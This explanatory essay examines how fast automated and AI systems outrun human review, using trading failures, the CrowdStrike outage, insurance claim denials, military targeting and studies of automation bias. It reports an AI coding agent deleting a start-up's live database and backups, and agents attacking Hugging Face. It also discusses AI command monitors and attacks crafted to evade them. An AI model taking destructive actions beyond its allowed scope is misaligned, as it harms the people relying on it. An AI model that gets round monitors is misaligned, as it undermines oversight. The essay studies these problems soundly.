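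Governments can partly choose how much time they will have to decide. A country that keeps all its nuclear missiles at known sites may feel it has to launch them before an attack destroys them. If it also has missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find, it can wait to see whether the attack is real and still retaliate.

### Hitting targets and winning the war

Cooper said American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But according to O'Connor, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil export route, was effectively blocked. Both accounts can be true, since an army can destroy most of its targets without making the enemy government give in.

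Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He said targeting systems are designed to produce as many valuable military targets as possible and do not address whether hitting more of them will win the war. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, similarly argues that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI's help.

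By July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources. American leaders had said similar things about Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. Suppose planners hit the most valuable targets first, and each thousand is worth half as much as the thousand before. The first 2,000 then provide three-quarters of everything that bombing can achieve, and the next 11,000 provide the rest. Faster targeting reaches that total sooner but does not increase it. Amdahl's law similarly implies that faster targeting shortens a war only to the extent that targeting was delaying victory.

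Faster warnings still made pilots safer, whether or not the war achieved its aims, and an early strike on a launcher may prevent an attack. A slower American campaign might also have gone worse. But the number of targets hit cannot show whether it would have, because it measures what American forces did rather than how Iran responded.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies existing military tasks. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries could ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm but rarely do.

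Assessing what strikes achieved takes much longer than counting them. Staff can often see within a day whether a missile destroyed a building, but they may need weeks to establish who was inside and months to learn whether the bombing has changed the enemy's decisions. At the pace of the first four days in Iran, American forces would hit another 15,000 targets in the first month of waiting for those answers.

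## What happens when errors arrive faster than people notice them?

Like the bombing campaign in Iran, any fast system can run ahead of its results, and if it has a fault, it repeats the mistake until someone stops it. The damage by then is roughly

loss = decisions per minute × error rate × cost per error × detection lag in minutes

Suppose the clerks in a payments office together make 10 decisions a minute and get 2% wrong, and each mistake costs 50 dollars. If the manager finds and corrects the problem after an eight-hour day, the loss is 10 × 0.02 × 50 × 480 = 4,800 dollars. The office then buys software that makes 1,000 decisions a minute and gets only 0.5% wrong. If the manager still takes a day, the loss is 120,000 dollars. The software's error rate is a quarter of the clerks', but it makes 100 times as many decisions, so the loss is 25 times as large. To keep the loss at 4,800 dollars,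 the manager would have to stop the software within about 19 minutes.

This assumes that the software never runs out of cases. If the office had only the 4,800 cases that its clerks decide in a day, the software would finish them in five minutes and make 24 mistakes where the clerks would have made 96. Speed increases the total loss when there is always more to decide, as in share trading, or when it leads an institution to open cases it would otherwise have left alone. (Australia's Robodebt scheme opened only about two inquiries a minute, but the government let it run for years.)

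The four numbers also affect one another. People usually spot a fault that ruins every decision sooner than one that ruins a few. If the office's software got everything wrong and the manager stopped it after a minute, the loss would be 50,000 dollars, less than half of what the 0.5% error rate costs in a day.

### Errors with a single cause

The formula gives an average, and the worst day can be far worse. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% wrong. If the errors are independent, it will make between 80 and 120 errors on about 95% of days. But suppose instead that it makes no errors on 99 days out of 100, and on the hundredth a fault makes every decision wrong. The average is still 100 errors a day, but all 10,000 errors happen on one day. Making more decisions a day does not spread the errors more evenly, because the fault affects the additional decisions too.

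Most systems fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe how strongly errors tend to occur together with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when they all happen at once. For *n* decisions with an error rate *e*, the standard deviation of the number of errors (roughly, how far a typical day is from the average) is

√(*n* × *e* × (1 − *e*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

In the example, this daily swing is about 10 errors if *ρ* is 0 and about 100 if *ρ* is 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 is easy to miss when testing a few hundred decisions.

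Copies of a program with fixed rules will all make the same mistake on the same case. Clerks share faults too, for instance when they all follow the same wrong manual, but they interpret it differently, and one of them may question it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over 460 million dollars because of a software fault. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

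The fault was in a router, a program with fixed rules that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg, but left the code in place. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
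3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. The new code responded to the same marker on an order that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which went on buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete.

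The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight was left with 3.5 billion dollars of shares it did not want, and had sold another 3.15 billion dollars of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In terms of the loss formula, it made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, nearly all of them wrong, and lost an average of 115 dollars on each, or about 10 million dollars a minute. Knight did not know its final loss until it had got rid of the shares. Its own trades had moved prices against it. In 37 companies, the share price moved by over 10% while Knight did more than half of the trading.

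Staff at Knight could have noticed the fault before it cost anything. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed a problem as soon as the market opened, when they saw large positions building up in one account. Most of the 45 minutes therefore went on finding the cause and stopping it. The account held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so it became less accurate as the router traded faster.

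The account had a limit of 2 million dollars. If Knight's positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. Nobody could have reacted in time, but software could have stopped the orders if Knight had connected the limit to the router.

Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, perhaps suspecting it because it was the latest change. Marked orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that this made the problem worse, but did not report when it happened or how much of the loss came afterward. If each server received an equal share of new orders, the repair would have increased the number of orders that went wrong eightfold.

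Staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that. The firm had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could fail in a similar way. The SEC (2013) fined the firm 12 million dollars, about as much as it had lost every 70 seconds, on average, during the incident.

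### When programs react to one another

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, even though most of the programs involved seem to have worked as their designers intended, unlike Knight's router, which was broken.

The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the SEC and of the regulator for futures markets. It concentrates on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary, which gives this sequence in New York time:

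- By 2:30 p.m., after bad news about European government debt, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen to 2.65 billion dollars, from nearly 6 billion that morning.
- At 2:32, a fund manager's program started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. It aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- Fast trading firms bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell by 3%.
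- In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast firms traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to 58 million dollars.
- At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in E-minis for five seconds.
- When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and it soon began to rise.

The seller's program used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb. This normally makes sense, but volume rises whenever a contract changes hands, even if nobody wants to keep it. Suppose fast firms buy 1,000 contracts and pass them round five times. This adds 5,000 to the volume, so the program sells about 450 more, although no long-term investor has bought any. The fast firms then have more contracts to get rid of, and trading them raises the volume again.

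The seller might have avoided this by taking longer. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same fund manager used a mixture of people and programs that took price and time into account, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold that many in 20 minutes. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Yueshen estimates that selling in a disordered market cost the fund manager between 98.6 and 229.8 million dollars, or about 2 to 6% of the value of what it was selling.

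A second collapse followed in individual shares, and this time some firms' caution made it worse. Many dealers had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check why. Some dealers then offered worse prices, and others left the market. A few switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares. Each firm had good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that some sellers found no real buyers. Their orders went to token bids that dealers had posted only because they were obliged to quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about 40 dollars to one cent and recovered within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

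### Why the price fell, and why it stopped

The regulators' staff put most weight on the large sale in an already volatile market. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed this. It calculated that the fund manager made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold over half of its contracts while the price was rising.

Even if both figures are right, they don't rule out the sale as a cause, because much of the other volume came from firms passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the fund manager sold about 35,000. If the fund manager had sold nothing and everyone else had traded the same amounts, long-term selling would not have exceeded long-term buying.

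The fast firms could not have absorbed a surplus of that size. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, and identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The researchers found that the second-by-second relationship between changes in those holdings and changes in the price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. The fast traders therefore do not seem to have panicked or changed strategy. They kept buying and reselling quickly, but this time there were too few other buyers.

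In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a form of manipulation called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to charges that included contributing to the crash, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports, and later received a year of home detention. But his plea does not show how much effect his orders had. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used order and trade records timed to the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. Most of his spoofing orders were far from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no relationship with later price changes. Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to his orders anyway, because firms keep those programs secret.

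It is also unclear why the price stopped falling. The exchange's software pauses trading when incoming orders would push the E-mini's price more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%, outside its recent range. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then holds an auction to set a single opening price. The five-second pause is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, but it is a very long time for a trading program. The auction also lets buyers and sellers trade with each other even if their orders arrive seconds apart.

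CME Group credits the pause with starting the recovery, and the regulators' staff also thought it helped. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices to ignore. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later, so some traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and accept that the late reports may have been a result of the crash. The label appeared shortly after the pause, so the effects of the two can't be separated using this event alone.

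### Could AI start a faster financial crisis?

The programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that systems that learn from data could calm a crisis or make it worse, depending on how severe the shock is and what goals their owners have set. They expect severe crises to unfold in minutes or hours rather than the days or weeks they used to take.

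Their argument depends on a choice every bank faces under stress, whether to sell risky investments or hold them. Suppose an investment is worth 100 if every bank holds it and 70 if other banks sell first. A bank that sells immediately gets 95. If *p* is the chance that the others will sell, holding is worth 100 − 30*p* on average. The bank should sell once *p* exceeds one in six, even if it thinks the investment is sound.

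When other banks need a day to sell assets, a bank can wait for news or call its regulator, and a central bank can offer loans overnight. If the others can sell within a minute, the bank has to act on a guess about what they will do. Language models are fast enough to make this decision. If AI systems quickly identify a small shock as harmless, all the banks could hold their assets. But if the systems indicate that a run has started, each bank has reason to sell before the rest.

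Central banks have begun to examine the risk, but there is little direct evidence yet. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell them at the same time. It also suggested that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI.

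*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, reports contrary evidence. Hansen and Lee had language models repeat laboratory studies of herding. In these studies, traders see a private hint about an investment and what others have done. The models relied more on their own hints than people had, and followed the crowd less. However, when the instructions told them to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd where doing so was rational.

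This is reassuring about copying but less so about shared errors, because traders in such experiments receive separate hints. In a real market, thousands of copies of one model might read the same misleading headline and sell without copying each other, just as a single fault can ruin every decision made on the same day.

### Eight million computers in 78 minutes

The security company CrowdStrike must send updates quickly, because intruders can spread through a network within minutes. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows computers a file of new rules for recognising attacks. The file required a check of 21 pieces of information, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike reported that August that a flaw in its program for checking new files had let this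 one through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, an average of 109,000 a minute. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, more than ten times Knight's loss.

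Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of those that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the file. If that took 15 minutes each, 8.5 million computers would need over 2 million hours of work. The error was detected fairly quickly, and most of the harm came from the work needed to repair each computer. CrowdStrike's chief executive said about 97% of the affected Windows systems were working again six days after the update.

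A fast AI system that sends its decisions to millions of devices would run the same risk if a bad decision disabled the connection needed to correct it, although neither a learned model nor an automated decision to release the file caused this outage.

### One wrong decision by an AI agent

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

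The company's founder, Jer Crane, said a single command deleted both the data and the backups stored with it, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. He blamed Railway, the company that stored them, for allowing this. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the agent had been trying to fix a mismatch in login details and found an access key that PocketOS had not realised could delete stored data. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Some of these details come from the chatbot's own explanation of its behaviour, which may be wrong, but the accounts of the deletion and the outage do not depend on it.

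The number of decisions per minute hardly mattered here, because a single command deleted the data, and it would have done so just as quickly if a person had typed it. The agent's speed probably mattered more before the command, when an engineer who found an unfamiliar key might have stopped to ask a colleague what it could do. Once the agent had sent the command, nobody could have intervened in time, and the harm depended on whether PocketOS could recover the data.

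People can also take much longer to identify a fast system than the system takes to do damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its technical report on the incident.

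## Can people review decisions made at machine speed?

People can stop a fast system's mistakes by checking its decisions before they take effect. Suppose a system makes 600 decisions an hour and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 1,800 minutes of work every hour, which needs 30 reviewers. An office with only five reviewers can either check 100 decisions an hour properly, which is one in six, or spend 30 seconds on every decision.

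Even one in six is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers are never idle. Cases arrive unevenly, and a reviewer cannot use a quiet spell to check cases that have not arrived yet. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and checking times vary at random, a case takes an average of 1 / (capacity − arrivals) hours, including the wait, with both rates measured in cases per hour. If a reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour, each case takes 12 minutes on average when 15 arrive per hour, but 60 minutes when 19 arrive. At 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

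Five reviewers decide cases sooner if they share one queue than if each has a separate one, because no reviewer sits idle while a case waits for a colleague. If 95 cases arrive an hour, sharing cuts the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to about 14.

Rushing reduces delays even more. If the reviewer with 19 arrivals an hour shortens each check from three minutes to two, the average time falls from 60 minutes to five and a half. A manager who looks only at waiting times will see a great improvement, but the errors that the shorter checks miss come to light much later, if at all.

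### How long reviewers spend

The American health insurer Cigna has a system called PXDX that compares each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. The system uses fixed rules, not a learned model. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors used PXDX to reject over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken about 15,000 hours.

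Patients suing Cigna in California allege the same 1.2 seconds, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. As a rough check, one doctor's monthly totals show 121,000 rejections in two months. Even if the doctor did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim got less than ten seconds.

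Former Cigna executives said that having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before rejecting it could cost a few hundred dollars. That was often as much as the claim was worth, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. This changed when rejecting claims became cheap. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did had to contest the rejection of a $350 blood test until an independent doctor ruled, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary.

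The evidence about Gaza is weaker. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. An unnamed officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure it was a man (Longreads, 2024). Fortune (2024) could not verify the sources' accounts. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and calls its information systems merely tools for analysts. It also says analysts must verify each target independently, according to The Conversation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems.

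If the officer's account is accurate, a shortage of time may not fully explain the short checks. Common Dreams quotes the officer as describing "dozens of them every day", but even 60 checks of 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes. The officer said staff had checked more carefully at first but came to rely on the system, and the magazine reported that the army did not require a thorough check. Another Israeli officer did blame the volume, telling Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

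Coding agents, programs that write code and run commands on a computer, can ask users to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approved 97% of these requests. The figure comes from Anthropic's own product records, and the company was promoting an automatic alternative. A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because if 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A more revealing figure is that 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

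### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Experience reduces it but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

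The bias can also affect people who only have to watch. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of drivers let a partly automated car run straight into an object on the road. It also cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who warns that such people can end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case could be blamed in the same way.

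Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same applies to reviewing decisions, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves and makes fewer of them.

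Anthropic tested whether reviewers stay vigilant by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study and replacing one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Real developers may refuse more often, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Those lower stakes do not explain the decline during a session, although people with more at stake might tire more slowly.

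### Advice under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested how time pressure changes people's use of AI advice. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers and some without.

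The best medicine scored one point, and the second-best scored half a point. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people accepted.

| | No timer: score | Seconds per case | Poor advice accepted | Timer: score | Seconds per case | Poor advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
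| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, time pressure made them accept much more of the poor advice. Yet their scores hardly fell, while the scores of people without AI fell sharply. Accepting the advice was usually sensible, because the AI scored 0.70 on its own, far better than a hurried person did. Accepting advice this readily would be harmful if the AI were worse than its users.

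The results look less encouraging when the person's job is to check the machine. Spending 41 seconds on each case added only about 0.04 points to the AI's own score, and spending 76 seconds, without time pressure, added about 0.07. Under the delay-error rule, such a check would be worthwhile only if errors were serious.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes, and people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. This may be why that experiment, unlike the main one, showed no reliable increase in overreliance under time pressure. Reviewers who get used to rushing during a busy month may therefore keep rushing after their workload falls.

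Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice seems to help those who rely on it most. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how much poor advice they accepted. On hard questions under time pressure, the half that accepted more scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about equally well either way and were quicker with the advice first. The researchers explored these differences after the fact, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

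Time pressure can reduce reliance on AI as well as increase it. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people given less time to revise an answer they had already chosen usually relied on the AI less. People in a hurry seem to fall back on whichever answer is already in front of them, so it matters whether reviewers see the AI's decision before or after forming their own.

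Later work suggests that hurrying is only part of the problem. In early 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgment as one's own. Their participants could consult a chatbot on short reasoning problems, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. People did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, with or without time pressure.

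### A company that doubled its output

Reviewers at work can also change what they review and how they review it, which short experiments do not capture. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 software developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before the company adds it to the shared code.

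Developers reached the target in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more developers. But the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
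| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers' capacity for careful review seems to have been fixed, and most of the extra work got either a quick approval or only an automated check. If the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, about nine times as many changes went through without human review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

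This had little visible effect on quality. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Reversals are better evidence than the merge rate, because lenient reviewers will approve bad changes too, but careless review should let through more faults that the company later has to undo. Still, a security hole or badly organised code may take years to cause trouble, and He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. It is also unclear whether the AI reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch, or whether people had been catching few of them.

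Human review still slowed some work. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company chose which changes to label as AI-written, so the labeled changes may have been harder in ways that size does not measure.

AI accounts for only part of the doubling. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and the main estimate by He and colleagues attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to the tools. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, which makes it a favourable case. Even there, much of the growth in output depended on accepting less human review.

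### Faster analysis and slower executives

The consultancy McKinsey argued in autumn 2026 that executives who receive large amounts of AI analysis "may even make decisions more slowly than they used to", The Tribune reported. In one of its examples, a junior team produced analysis 10 to 20 times faster and compared three to five times as many scenarios, but executives needed longer to review the results because they did not know what assumptions and data they were based on.

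McKinsey is a consultancy that sells advice on making such decisions, and it illustrates this view with unnamed companies. In another of its examples, a strategy team cut five weeks of financial analysis to less than two days, according to The Tribune. That saves at least 23 working days, so the whole decision would take longer only if executives spent over 23 more working days on it. It seems more plausible that the executives' part of the work grows and uses up some of the time saved. They could also fall behind if faster analysis brings them more decisions to make.

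### Which decisions to check

Reviewers who cannot check every decision can check a random sample. If they examine 300 decisions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At three minutes per decision, the review takes 15 hours, whether the system has made 10,000 decisions or ten million. Random audits can therefore keep up with a system of any speed, provided the reviewers can recognise errors.

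Reviewers can detect a very bad system by checking a small sample of its decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually found that 85% of the fully automated fraud findings by its MiDAS system were wrong. If the rate was similar from the start, a random check of 20 findings in the first month would have turned up about 17 wrong ones, and the agency could have stopped the system almost two years earlier than it did.

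Regular sampling also helps reviewers notice problems sooner. If the five reviewers check 100 of the 600 decisions each hour and the error rate jumps from 1% to 10%, they will find about ten errors in the next hour instead of one. But about 50 other errors will go through, so sampling is not enough when decisions are irreversible.

Israel's army reportedly approved extensive use of Lavender after an audit. Unnamed sources cited by Ynetnews said the intelligence unit had checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. If so, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people it marked would have been marked wrongly. The audit estimated how many errors there were but didn't identify the people affected, and confirming that a target was a man would have caught few of the errors.

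Reviewers can catch more errors if they choose cases well. Suppose 12 of the 600 decisions each hour are wrong. A random check of 100 will catch two on average. If eight of the errors are among the 100 decisions the system rates least certain, checking those instead will catch four times as many. But uncertain cases tend to be hard, and if each takes six minutes to review instead of three, the reviewers can check only 50 an hour.

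Ranking decisions for review by uncertainty misses errors that the system makes with high confidence, as does a cascade of fast and slow models. An office can guard against this by reserving perhaps a fifth of its checks for randomly chosen decisions.

Ranking decisions by stakes helps when some errors do much more harm than others. It might also make people more attentive. Anthropic's users refused only 3% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. People may have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a command. Still, the same users seem able to be critical when judging the whole task rather than one of its many steps. McKinsey also recommends saving senior executives' attention for uncertain, high-stakes decisions, but this is advice, not evidence that the approach works.

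### Machines that check machines

AI can also do the checking. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for most individual and small-team users in August 2026, uses a separate model to examine each command and block dangerous ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study where human testers caught 13.6%, and it did not get worse in longer sessions. But Anthropic did not report how many safe commands it blocked, so the 89% figure alone doesn't show how well it distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

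Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model did the grading.

A second check adds less if it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose a system gets 2% of decisions wrong. If a checker misses 10% of those errors, and its failures are unrelated to the system's, 0.2% of all decisions will be uncaught errors. If the checker shares the misconception behind half of the system's errors, that figure will be at least 1%, or at least five times as many.

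Research on scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than those of human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Three AI reviewers are therefore likely to find fewer distinct problems than their number of comments suggests. But adding one AI to a group of people can help, since 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

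Scientists who received AI reviews at a large AI conference had similarly mixed views. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of those surveyed found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI missed points a person would probably have caught. These studies measured what reviewers noticed in papers, so they are only indirect evidence of what AI checkers would miss in loan decisions or code.

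People and machines can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 137 (15%) of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 it missed. Some of the missed commands probably looked harmless to both. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

A checker also has to withstand people who try to get around it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve auto mode. Auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests people will review these changes better if the agent has not already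 asked them to approve 50 harmless commands.

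## Which ways of slowing a fast system work?

When people cannot check a fast system's decisions one by one, they can slow it down or build in limits that stop it. The time available to stop it is the largest acceptable loss divided by the rate of loss. Knight Capital lost about 10 million dollars a minute, so a firm prepared to lose 1 million would have had six seconds to stop the orders, which only software could do reliably. Australia's Robodebt scheme did its harm over four years, so judges and ministers had plenty of time to stop it. An automatic cut-off would not have helped, because the software was doing what the government wanted.

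### Removing the prize for being first

Races to trade on out-of-date prices need a different remedy, because each trade does little harm and the software is working properly. In the frequent batch auction that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed, an exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then matches them at a single price. A dealer whose offer has gone out of date nearly always has time to cancel it before the auction. If the dealer doesn't cancel in time, the buyers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards what the shares are now worth. The exchange divides shares among tied orders in proportion to their size (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026), so arriving a microsecond earlier gives a trader no advantage.

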